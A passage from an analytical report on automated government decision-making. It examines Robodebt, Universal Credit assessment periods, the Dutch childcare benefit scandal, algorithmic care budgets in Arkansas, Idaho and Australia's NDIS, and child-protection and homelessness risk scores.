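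Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because averaging alone could not prove a debt. When the department lost, it obtained better evidence for that claimant and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants were unlikely to learn about them. Appeals made exceptions for the few people confident enough to appeal, but did not correct the calculation.

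Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which later exposed the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, investigated Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that its business rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. A law firm advised in 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the Department of Social Services left that advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after the Solicitor-General gave similar advice in September 2019.

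The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It objected to more than the illegality. Fortnightly assessment exists to help people in the fortnights when they have little or no money, but averaging treated them as though they had been earning then. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also found the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

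The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to explain their automation in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts inspect the business rules. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems, and a debt recovery policy that took account of each person's circumstances before collection began. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms adopted or planned since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

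### Compensation and accountability

The government announced in 2020 that it would refund the averaged debts people had paid and cancel the rest. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021. When Murphy approved the settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

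After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers went back to court and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which broadly means that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. It puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the original budget measure was expected to save A$1.7 billion.

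The court awarded A$35 million of the compensation to the company that financed the case, which leaves an average of about A$3,500 per person. The company has since appealed over its payout, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. The government planned to pay claimants before the end of 2026 and proposed a law to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the law in September.

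Individual officials have faced limited consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people and found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC did not refer either to prosecutors because important admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. It made no corruption finding against Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development as social services minister and later became prime minister.

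### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are unemployed or on low pay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recalculates it every month, using payroll data that employers send to the tax authority. Each claimant has a one-month "assessment period", and its start date depends on when they first claimed. The regulations based the calculation on the wages a person received during that period.

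This works well for someone whose payday falls in the middle of the period, but it causes problems when payday is close to the boundary. Suppose a claimant's period begins on the last day of each month, and her employer pays her on the last working day. In 2018 her August wages arrived on Friday 31 August, the first day of a new period. September ended on a Sunday, so her employer paid her on Friday 28 September, in the same period. Her October wages came on 31 October, the day after the next period ended. She had worked normally and received one wage a month, but DWP's computer recorded two wages in one period and none in the next.

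The error leaves some claimants worse off over the two months. Some claimants, including parents, have a work allowance, an amount they can earn before their benefit falls. For a parent who received help with rent, it was £198 a month in 2018–19, and each pound earned above it reduced the benefit by 63 pence. If she earns £800 a month, the normal reduction is 63 percent of £602, or about £379. With two wages in one period, the reduction is 63 percent of £1,402, or about £883, so her benefit is about £504 lower than usual. In the following period she has no wages, so the allowance goes unused. Over the two months she loses about £125.

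Months end on a weekend three or four times a year, so the loss recurs. Danielle Johnson, a single mother in this position, estimated that it cost her about £500 a year. She and three other single mothers took DWP to court.

The mothers won in the High Court in 2019, where the judges read the regulations as allowing DWP to adjust the figures when two months' wages fell into one period. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020) and held that DWP had applied the regulations correctly. The mothers still won, because the court found it irrational for the minister to leave the problem unsolved. Irrationality is a very hard test to meet in English law, since a policy can be unwise or harsh without being irrational.

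DWP defended the result partly by citing the cost of changing an automated system. It also argued that any calculation has to draw a line somewhere, and that people with other pay cycles would want adjustments too. These are serious points, because Universal Credit serves millions of people, and a system that needed an official to interpret every payslip would be slow and make mistakes of its own. But the problem before the court was narrow, and DWP could predict it from a calendar. It affected tens of thousands of people, would continue for years and discouraged the regular work that the benefit was supposed to reward. The judges concluded that no reasonable minister would have weighed the costs of a solution so heavily against those harms.

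The government amended the regulations in November 2020. When someone paid monthly receives two wages in one assessment period, DWP can now count one of them in a different period to keep the pattern regular.

The amendment does not help people on other pay cycles, and the courts have not extended the *Johnson* decision to all of them. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which would have exempted her from a cap on total benefits if DWP had looked at her weekly hours. But her employer paid her every four weeks, and DWP compared each payment with a calendar month's pay for 16 hours a week. A month averages about 4.3 weeks, so each payment covered 64 hours when she needed about 69. She fell short in 11 of 12 monthly periods and was capped. The High Court found this irrational as well, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2021.

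### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected costs and income, and works out the final amount later. Parents must pay the rest of the bill themselves. For many years, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her whole share lost the right to the entire benefit, including the part that had covered childcare her children had received.

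For example, a family might have childcare costs of €12,000. The benefit covers 90 percent, or €10,800, and the parents owe the remaining €1,200. They can prove that they paid €700 of it. On a proportional approach, they have shown costs of €11,500, which entitles them to €10,350, so they must repay €450. On the strict reading, they must repay the full €10,800, more than 20 times the €500 they cannot prove they paid. Parents who had received the benefit for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros.

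The strictness had political support. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that criminal gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register briefly at Dutch addresses and claim benefits. Paying benefits in advance made this fraud easy, and politicians wanted the tax authority to stop it. A parent who pays nothing towards childcare may be part of a real fraud, in which a childminding agency bills the state for care that nobody provided. The all-or-nothing rule treated a parent who had lost a receipt the same as a parent involved in such a fraud.

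From 2013 the authority also used a risk model that learned from past cases to select applications for closer checking. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official examined the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why the model had selected them. The score affected which families had to produce several years of paperwork, but the strict rule set the size of the debt, because any gap in that paperwork meant a family owed the whole benefit. Families whom the model never selected could have the same gaps and keep their money. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

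Software was only part of the process. Special fraud teams targeted whole childminding agencies, and in 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised this as disproportionate in 2017. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which meant they could not get an affordable repayment plan.

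Parents who went to court usually lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law gave the authority no room to award part of the benefit or reduce the debt. In October 2019 it reversed its position, although Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions. It ruled that parents who had paid part of their costs could be entitled to a proportional amount, and that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family before deciding how much to recover. The Council of State reviewed its own record in 2021 and admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

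Families lost homes, jobs and relationships while they tried to repay the money. Between 2015 and 2021, child protection authorities placed more than 1,600 children from affected families in care. It is uncertain how many of these placements the scandal caused. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that, on average, the repayment demands had made child protection measures more likely. Debt may still have led to such measures in some families.

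A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Prosecutors decided not to pursue a criminal case against the tax authority.

Redress has been slow. The government pays parents it recognises as victims at least €30,000 and cancels many of their debts. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000. The flat payment got money to people quickly, but it is itself a fixed calculation. It is generous to a parent who repaid €2,000 but far too little for one who lost a house. Parents with larger losses can therefore claim more, but someone has to examine each family's case, and many were still waiting for a decision about five years after the government resigned.

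### Unlawful, literal and strict rules

Following the law would have prevented most of the harm Robodebt did. The law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and the older procedure of asking for pay records did this reasonably well. Nobody needed unusual compassion or moral insight to see that an annual total could not show what someone had earned in March. Officials followed a written procedure that contradicted the law, so Robodebt is a poor example of officials following the law too closely.

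The law would have protected people less if the government had asked Parliament to authorise averaging, as its lawyers advised, and Parliament had agreed. The woman with no income from January to June would have legally owed A$3,172, and someone would have had to object that the debt was unjust. Demands for five-year-old payslips from people who really had been overpaid also have to be challenged as unjust.

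In *Johnson*, the computer was already applying the regulation correctly, so better compliance would not have helped. A caseworker with the power to move a payday into the right month could have helped, but not all caseworkers would have used that power, and claimants who did not understand why their benefit had fallen would not have known to ask. The same problem arose whenever certain dates coincided, so a program could detect it. It was most important for officials and ministers to exercise judgement, because they could see the pattern and change the rule for everyone.

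The Dutch case is harder to classify. If the tax authority had obeyed the law against discrimination, it would have chosen different families to investigate, but it would still have demanded the whole benefit back from anyone with a gap in their records. Officials could say that the size of the debts complied with the law, and until 2019 they could cite the Council of State in support. Yet the court eventually ruled that the same law allowed for proportionality. While officials and judges agreed on a harsh reading of the law, officials could not rely on compliance to reach the right answer.

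Giving Dutch officials more discretion might not have helped much either. The fraud teams already had some, and they used it to stop payments before they had investigated. An official who believes a family is part of a fraud is unlikely to grant it an exception. A proportional calculation would have protected most parents without depending on anyone's sympathy, because the family in the example would have lost €450 over a missing €500. Some cases would still have needed judgement. A parent whose childminding agency had forged the receipts might have been unable to prove that she had paid anything, and even a proportional rule would then have left her owing the full amount.

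## Formulas that set care hours and disability budgets

A benefits agency starts from sums of money, such as wages and childcare bills, but an agency that pays for help at home has to turn a description of a person's body and daily life into hours or dollars. If it uses a formula, someone must decide in advance which parts of the description will count.

### From an answer to an amount of care

The process usually starts with an interview. An assessor, often a nurse, works through a questionnaire about washing, eating, moving around, memory and so on. Each answer has a score, such as 0 for someone who dresses alone and 4 for someone who needs another person to do all of it. Some systems then sort people into groups by their scores and give everyone in a group the same hours. Others put the scores into an equation.

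A hypothetical equation sets the yearly budget at $8,000, plus $2,000 for each point of difficulty with mobility and $3,000 for each point with self-care. A man who scores 3 for mobility and 4 for self-care gets $8,000 + $6,000 + $12,000, or $26,000. He also has seizures at night and needs someone in the house while he sleeps. If the questionnaire covers only daytime tasks, the assessor has nowhere to record this. If it asks about seizures but the equation has no term for them, the assessor records the answer and his budget is still $26,000.

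Statisticians often choose the weights by regression, which finds the values that bring the equation's results closest to what the agency spent on people in the past. A need that few of those people had may get no weight, even if it is expensive to meet. Past underfunding also carries over into the new budgets. Because the equation predicts an average, if three men with identical scores need $20,000, $22,000 and $36,000, it could give each of them $26,000 and leave the third man $10,000 short.

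A nurse who can set care hours herself might notice a client's seizures and add a night carer, but she might also favour the clients she likes.

### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help with tasks such as getting out of bed and bathing. Medicaid paid for an aide for 56 hours a week. In 2016 an assessor entered Dobbs's answers into a computer, and her weekly hours fell to 32, although her condition had not improved. Colin Lecher reported her case in a 2018 article for The Verge.

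Arkansas nurses previously used the questionnaire as a guide and decided the hours themselves. Under the new system, called Resource Utilization Groups, software used about 60 of nearly 300 answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours. The nurse still visited and asked the questions but could not add hours.

The state argued that nurses' decisions were subjective and that people with similar needs should get similar care. Some people did gain hours. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan researcher behind the system, told Lecher that it was meant to divide scarce care fairly, not to determine how much care a person needs. Even if the software ranked Dobbs correctly against every other recipient in Arkansas, 32 hours could still have been too few to get her through the week.

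Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who fought the cuts, kept a list of what he called algorithmic absurdities. In one, an assessor answered a question about foot problems by recording that an amputee had none. The answer was literally correct, but it made the person look healthier than someone with a sore foot.

The court cases also exposed ordinary mistakes. A software company had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes-related problems. A separate error in the coding of cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. If nurses had still set the hours, they could have given those clients more care without knowing anything about the code.

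Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and others who had lost hours sued the state. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system, and a trial judge made the order permanent in May 2018. The claimants won on procedural grounds, because the department had not properly told the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. Arkansas law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. The courts did not decide that the hours were too low, so Arkansas could have lawfully adopted the same 23 groups by announcing them first. In 2019 the state switched to a method that assigns time to individual tasks, such as bathing.

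### Idaho's unexplained budgets

Idaho used an equation to set yearly budgets for around 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor scored each person's abilities and needs, and a "budget tool" converted the scores into a limit on what Medicaid would spend. When many of the budgets fell, families asked how the state had calculated them. According to Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, who represented them in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, officials first replied that the formula was a trade secret.

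The state's letters gave the new budget without properly explaining why it was lower. A mother reading such a letter cannot tell whether the assessor misunderstood an answer, her son's scores improved or the state changed a weight in its formula, so she does not know what to dispute at a hearing. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected people from cuts based on these letters.

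When the families' lawyers were able to examine the formula, they found serious faults. Its designers had started with the records of past recipients but discarded about two-thirds of them because of missing or nonsensical entries. If the discarded records came disproportionately from people with complicated needs, the formula would have fitted those people less well than everyone else.

In March 2016 the federal judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, which violated due process. He ordered the state to test the tool regularly, improve its letters and make sure people had someone to help them appeal. The ruling went further than *Ledgerwood*, because a state cannot fix an unreliable formula by publishing it. But it did not forbid formulas, and Idaho agreed to develop a better one in a settlement approved in 2017.

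### Australia's new way of setting budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) supports about 760,000 Australians with permanent and significant disabilities and pays out more than A$50 billion a year. Officials at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) now build a plan by deciding which individual supports a person should have. In April 2027 the NDIA will start moving adults to a standard assessment followed by a set of calculation rules, and it expects to finish moving all participants by December 2030.

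An earlier government also tried to introduce a standard assessment, which sorted people into 400 "personas". Disability groups objected that 400 types could not capture the variety of people's needs. The government dropped the plan in July 2021, as iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* recounts.

Two laws are involved, though public debate often treats them as one. Amendments passed in 2024 created the new planning method. The 2026 law, the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act, came into force in stages from 20 August. It allows more automation and tightens eligibility. According to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), it also lets the minister reduce funding for whole groups of supports.

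The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes how the assessment should work. An NDIA assessor will talk to the person about 12 areas of life, including self-care, mobility, relationships and mental health, and record how often they need support and how much. The questions come from a modified I-CAN version 6 (the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs). Another questionnaire covers circumstances such as housing, work and help from family. Some people will also have one or more of 23 targeted assessments, on subjects such as epilepsy, swallowing and home modifications.

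The assessor puts the results in a report, and the NDIA uses rules called the budget method to calculate a budget from it. *New framework planning*, a fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, explains that the calculation depends on the type of support. For help at home, the NDIA multiplies the hours a person needs by an hourly price. For therapy, it mostly groups people by their level of need relative to others and gives each level a budget. Budgets for home modifications are based on a quote or a standard price, and a few supports have a single fixed amount. People will be able to move money between many of these supports, which gives them more choice than a plan that lists each one separately.

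Suppose an assessor finds that a woman needs 30 hours of help at home a week and that her sister provides 10 of them. At an invented price of A$70 an hour, the other 20 hours cost A$72,800 a year. If the sister is exhausted and about to stop, the woman needs funding for all 30 hours, which cost A$109,200. The planned rules allow for this, because the deduction for family help depends on how likely the help is to last as well as how often it is given. But the assessor has to ask whether the sister can carry on, and the woman may not want to answer truthfully if her sister is sitting beside her.

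The department proposes to give eligible people a default amount for help with taking part in the community, "rather than an amount determined through delegate discretion". A delegate is the NDIA official who approves the plan. A man who lives alone and sees nobody except his support worker could then get the same amount as an otherwise similar man with a busy social life, and the delegate could not increase it to account for his isolation.

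### What a computer may decide

The 2026 Act lets the NDIA's chief executive arrange for a computer program to take some administrative actions, including discretionary ones. In a submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no precedent in Australian law for such explicit permission.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how this permission is supposed to work. Before a program can make a discretionary decision, the chief executive must issue a standard operating procedure that lists the circumstances in which the answer is always yes and those in which it is always no. A program must be able to identify each circumstance objectively, and any case that matches nothing on the lists goes to a human. The memorandum's example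 is a claim for cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

Automatically approving a shower chair is unlikely to hurt anybody. Automatic refusals are riskier, and the scheme allows them. If a claim matches a circumstance on the "no" list, the program can refuse it even when the file also contains a fact that would have persuaded an official to approve it. Only claims that match no listed circumstance are sure to reach an official. The NDIA could prevent this by automating only approvals, which is close to what Brennan and colleagues recommended.

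The chief executive can replace an incorrect automated decision. Brennan and colleagues objected that, under the bill as introduced, nobody else in the agency could do so, and that corrections would accumulate in one office. They also worried that people would lose the right to an internal review. The revised memorandum states that existing review rights still apply to automated decisions and that the chief executive may personally review these decisions.

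These safeguards on automated decisions may not apply to budgets, although the budget rules will be public. According to the memorandum, the NDIA needs no special authority for software that only assists an official by performing calculations or recommending an outcome. The NDIA could treat a program that applies the budget method as this kind of assistance if a delegate then approves the plan.

### Who can change the budget

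In December 2025 The Guardian reported that NDIS plans would be "computer-generated", with much less human involvement. By contrast, the NDIA promises in *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), a web page current in December, that people will continue to make decisions that require judgement, "such as on plans".

Both accounts are partly right. A trained assessor will conduct the interview, and a delegate will check the report, review the budget and approve the plan. But NDIA staff must follow the budget method, so a delegate who thinks the result is too low cannot choose a higher figure. Brennan and colleagues reported that staff would only be able to ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The NDIA's promise about plans is also a matter of policy, since the Act lets the minister add more kinds of decision to the list for automation unless either house of Parliament vetoes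 the change.

A person who disagrees with the assessment can ask for a replacement. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Step 2. The support needs assessment* indicates that they would have to ask before the NDIA approves the plan, and a delegate would decide whether to agree. But many people will probably notice a problem only when they see the final budget. In August 2026, the department was still asking what should count as grounds for a replacement.

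After approval, the NDIA can vary a plan in a crisis or make small changes to it, and a person whose needs have changed significantly can request a full reassessment. These routes are more useful to someone whose circumstances have changed than to someone whose needs are the same but were never properly reflected in the formula. The NDIA will also use the budget method to calculate variations.

Georgia van Toorn, a sociologist quoted by Medianet (2025), warned that people would have no right to have the Administrative Review Tribunal review a computer-generated decision. The department replies that people will keep their rights of review and appeal. The disagreement is mostly about what the tribunal could do for someone who wins. A person can appeal against the decision to approve a plan, but the department has described the needs assessment as an "input" to that decision, not a decision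 itself. Brennan and colleagues explain that, on this reading, the tribunal could no longer write a better budget itself and could only order another assessment. That assessment would use the same questionnaire and rules, so it could correct a wrong answer but would still miss any needs the questionnaire doesn't cover.

Van Toorn also said that the NDIA would have no obligation to consider people's evidence, and People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* raised a similar concern about written evidence. The August paper partly addresses this concern. Most of the targeted assessments rely on reports from doctors or therapists, and an occupational therapist will still report on what wheelchair or home modification someone needs. The assessor then uses the report to fill in a questionnaire with set response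 options. A therapist may explain at length why a patient can transfer safely from bed to chair in the morning but not when tired, yet the explanation will affect the budget only if it fits one of the options. The paper gives clinicians a much smaller role in the core questions about daily support, which will largely determine the hours of help at home.

### Fairness, cost and the evidence for I-CAN

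The government argues that people with similar needs should get similar budgets, and that they often do not when each plan depends on how an official judges individual supports. An independent review recommended a standard assessment in 2023. The current system gives an advantage to families who are good at paperwork or can pay for persuasive reports, and a common questionnaire could reduce it. Published rules would also let people check the arithmetic, which families in Idaho had to go to court to do.

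The government's other argument is cost. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes the scheme's growth as unsustainable and says fraud has made it worse. In January 2026 Australia's federal and state leaders agreed to reduce yearly spending growth to 5 or 6 percent, or less. *Will the New NDIS Law Leave People Behind?* (Hay, 2026) cites a budget estimate that the reforms as a whole will save A$37.8 billion over four years, and reports that the government expects the number of participants to fall to about 600,000 by 2030.

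A limit on spending is legitimate, and a scheme that loses political support will not help disabled people. But consistency and savings are separate aims. A formula can treat two people with the same needs identically and give both too little, and a small reduction in one of its settings can lower thousands of budgets at once. Even without the new assessment, the NDIA has been reducing budgets for community participation and daily living skills since October 2026 as it reassesses people's plans. People who need support 24 hours a day may get a variation, but somebody has to apply within 90 days.

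Whether the new budgets will be fair also depends on how well I-CAN measures need. Researchers in Australia have developed the questionnaire over many years. Riches and colleagues tested early versions with about 1,000 disabled people and reported in 2009 that different assessors gave the same person similar scores. That is useful evidence, because a person's budget should not depend on who assesses them. The department therefore calls the method "independently validated". In NDIA's *New tool to deliver simpler pathway to disability supports*, the head of the Centre for Disability Studies, which helped develop I-CAN, calls version 6 evidence-based but a "starting point" for further refinement.

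Critics dispute that the validation covers what the NDIA plans to do. In its *Submission to New Framework Planning* (2026), Amaze objects that nobody has tested the NDIA's assessment tool for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026) reports an independent researcher's argument to the Senate that I-CAN version 6 has been neither properly validated nor independently reviewed. I-CAN does have research behind it, but the critics are right that this research doesn't cover the NDIA's plans. The NDIA is using a modified version, and a study of whether assessors agree cannot show that the modified questions work for people whose needs change from week to week, or that the budget method converts the scores into enough care.

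The NDIA is running mock assessments with participants to find out whether the resulting budgets suit their needs. This is the right thing to test, but the results will depend partly on who takes part. Volunteers who can manage a long interview may be easier to assess than the people whose budgets the formula is most likely to get wrong. In August 2026 the department was still adjusting the budget method and had not published the detailed calculations. It promised more information by the end of the year, a few months before the first adults are due to move to the new system.

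Australia has recently used a similar tool in aged care. Since its introduction, assessors have had to accept the level of support the software produces for an older person, according to Brennan and colleagues. People had made 834 requests for review by March 2026, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had opened an investigation by April. It is unclear from the number of requests how many results were wrong, and some older people who got too little help will not have asked for a review.

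## Risk and priority scores, and the inconsistency they are meant to reduce

Child protection agencies leave far more to individual workers' judgment than benefits agencies do. When someone in the United States reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means opening an investigation. If so, an investigator visits the family and may ask a court to place the child in foster care. Network for Public Health Law's *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (2025) gives an estimate that 37.4 percent of all children, and 53 percent of Black children, go through an investigation before they turn 18.

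Some agencies now give screeners a risk score to make these decisions more consistent. There is good evidence that consistency is a real problem.

### How much depends on the worker

The gap between 37.4 and 53 percent does not by itself show that workers are unfair, because poverty and other hardships also differ by race. Economists can separate a worker's influence from a family's circumstances because many agencies assign cases by rotation, which leaves the choice of worker largely to chance. If one worker's cases end in foster care much more often than a colleague's, differences between the families are unlikely to be the reason.

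Joseph Doyle's *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007) used the rotation of cases among investigators in Illinois to compare foster care with staying at home. Some investigators removed children more readily than others, so whether a child in a borderline case entered foster care could depend on whose turn it was. The borderline children who stayed at home tended to do better later, although the estimates were imprecise.

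Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, applied the same idea to screeners and investigators together, using more than 200,000 allegations. They found that Black children were 55 percent more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of this gap and investigators for the rest. The gap was concentrated among children at risk of maltreatment, so part of the problem may be that agencies leave white children in dangerous homes, which removing fewer Black children would not fix.

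Before Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a scoring tool in 2016, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). A statistical model rated the reports' risk, so these figures are evidence of poor screening only if the model is roughly right. There is less evidence about why workers differ. A literature review, *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, found that most research on workers' own characteristics used invented cases, and people may decide differently when a supervisor and a real family are involved.

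Statistical formulas also have a good record against experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared the two across 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts often did just as well, but they were clearly better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Formulas have an advantage partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts, while an expert's answer may change by the end of a long shift.

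In child protection, the usual alternative to a learned score is a checklist that a worker fills in by hand. Researchers in California compared the 7 percent of children rated most at risk under each method. In the model's group, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, against 50.3 percent in the checklist's. The model also did better at finding children with a later substantiated allegation of abuse (33.0 percent against 12.8). The lead researcher, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, also helped design Allegheny's tool, so independent replication would be useful, but the differences are large.

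### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County has used its tool since August 2016 for reports that the law allows it to dismiss, which make up most of the reports it receives. The screener enters the caller's allegations and identifies the people in the household. The software then looks these people up in a county database that combines records from several public services, and calculates a score from 1 to 20.

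Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe the second version of the model, which the county introduced in late 2018. They trained it on reports from 2010 to 2014 that the county had investigated. For each child they had 451 possible predictors, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little, kept 126 of them.

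The model predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the designers dropped that prediction because repeated calls can come from parents fighting over custody. They also noted that new reports were the most racially skewed step in the process.

Each score covers 5 percent of the children in the reports, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5 percent most likely to face removal. The report as a whole gets the score of its highest-scoring child. Under the 2019 policy, a score above 17 in a household with a child aged 16 or younger triggered the "high-risk protocol", which made an investigation the default. A supervisor could override the default but had to justify the decision in writing. Only 15 percent of children score above 17, but the protocol covered 24 percent of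 reports, because one high-scoring child is enough to raise the score of a whole report.

Going by the designers' test data, the high-risk label would apply to about 238 of every 1,000 investigated reports. About 113 of those would lead to a child's removal within two years, as would about 98 of the reports without the label. The label is therefore much better than a guess, but about half of the reports it flags would not lead to removal, and it misses nearly half of the removals.

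The county has since widened the automatic recommendation to dismiss a report. In 2019 it applied only to scores of 10 or below where every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 it applied to scores up to 12 where every child was at least 7. These limits determine which families get a visit by default. They cannot be derived from the model, because someone has to decide how many unnecessary investigations are justified to find one child the county would otherwise miss.

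When either protocol applies, screeners see only the label, not a number. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot sway their view of a family during a visit. Staff can also depart from the default, which they followed in 61 percent of cases in the first two years, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

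The best argument for the tool is that racial disparities narrowed after its introduction. Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports from before and after, and used reports the tool did not cover to account for other changes over time. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated families, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, roughly halved the gap in investigations. These results make it hard to argue that such tools simply automate prejudice.

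It is less clear whether families get more help. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that after the county introduced the tool's second version, it investigated more high-risk children, but the share of investigated children it accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Other policies changed at the same time, and acceptance also fell for reports outside the tool's scope, so the tool may not have caused the drop.

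### Removal as a proxy for harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm" within two years. The 2019 model was trained on removals, which are a proxy for harm. A removal depends both on what happened to the child and on how the investigator, lawyers and judge interpreted it. If investigators remove Black children more readily at the same level of risk, as Baron and colleagues found, a model trained on removals can reproduce that disparity as if it reflected a difference between families.

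Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged this concern and tried to address it with records from the local children's hospital. Children with the high-risk label had 46 percent higher odds of treatment for an abusive injury than other reported children. As a check, the researchers also looked at cancer, which should be unrelated to the score. Their odds of cancer were 23 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

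This is useful evidence that the score tracks more than official habits, but it is weaker than the researchers suggest. The score was linked to 23 percent higher odds of abusive injuries among Black children, compared with 60 percent among other children. It was also linked to 68 percent higher odds of cancer among children who were not Black, which is unlikely to be chance, so the score may partly pick up which families use the hospital more.

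The model also depends on a family's past contact with public services. Its predictors include earlier reports, months in the county jail, juvenile probation, any use of behavioural health services and whether Medicaid paid for the birth. Suppose two mothers have the same depression and trouble coping. One sees a private therapist and has never dealt with the county, while the other went to a public clinic and once asked a caseworker for help. The model has much more data about the second mother. A screener can recognise that asking for help was a good sign, but the model can treat it as one only if asking for help was generally linked to lower risk in the old data.

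*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national model in Latin America that scored children using 280 variables from seven government sources, with data on 3.9 million children. The model estimated how close a child was to a particular administrative intervention, but officials presented the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. It therefore directed caseworkers to children who resembled their past cases and missed those the state had never noticed, who were often the most vulnerable. Allegheny's tool avoids the worst of this problem because it only scores children whom somebody has already reported.

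### The VI-SPDAT and who gets housing

Homeless services in the United States have a different problem. Many more people need housing than the services can house. The federal government told local agencies to adopt a formal way of setting priorities, and many chose the VI-SPDAT (the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a short questionnaire that the consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions released in 2013. An interviewer asks mostly yes-or-no questions about matters such as emergency room visits, trouble with the police, abuse and drug use, and each answer can add a point. In the second version, a single adult could score up to 17, and a score of 8 or more pointed to permanent housing with support, the most intensive help available.

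The questionnaire was quick and free, and it gave agencies a basis for deciding whom to house other than whether a caseworker liked them. But its results, like those of the Australian penalty interviews, depended on how much people would tell a stranger. A mother who used drugs might deny it for fear of losing her children, and her answer would move her down the list even though her needs were the same.

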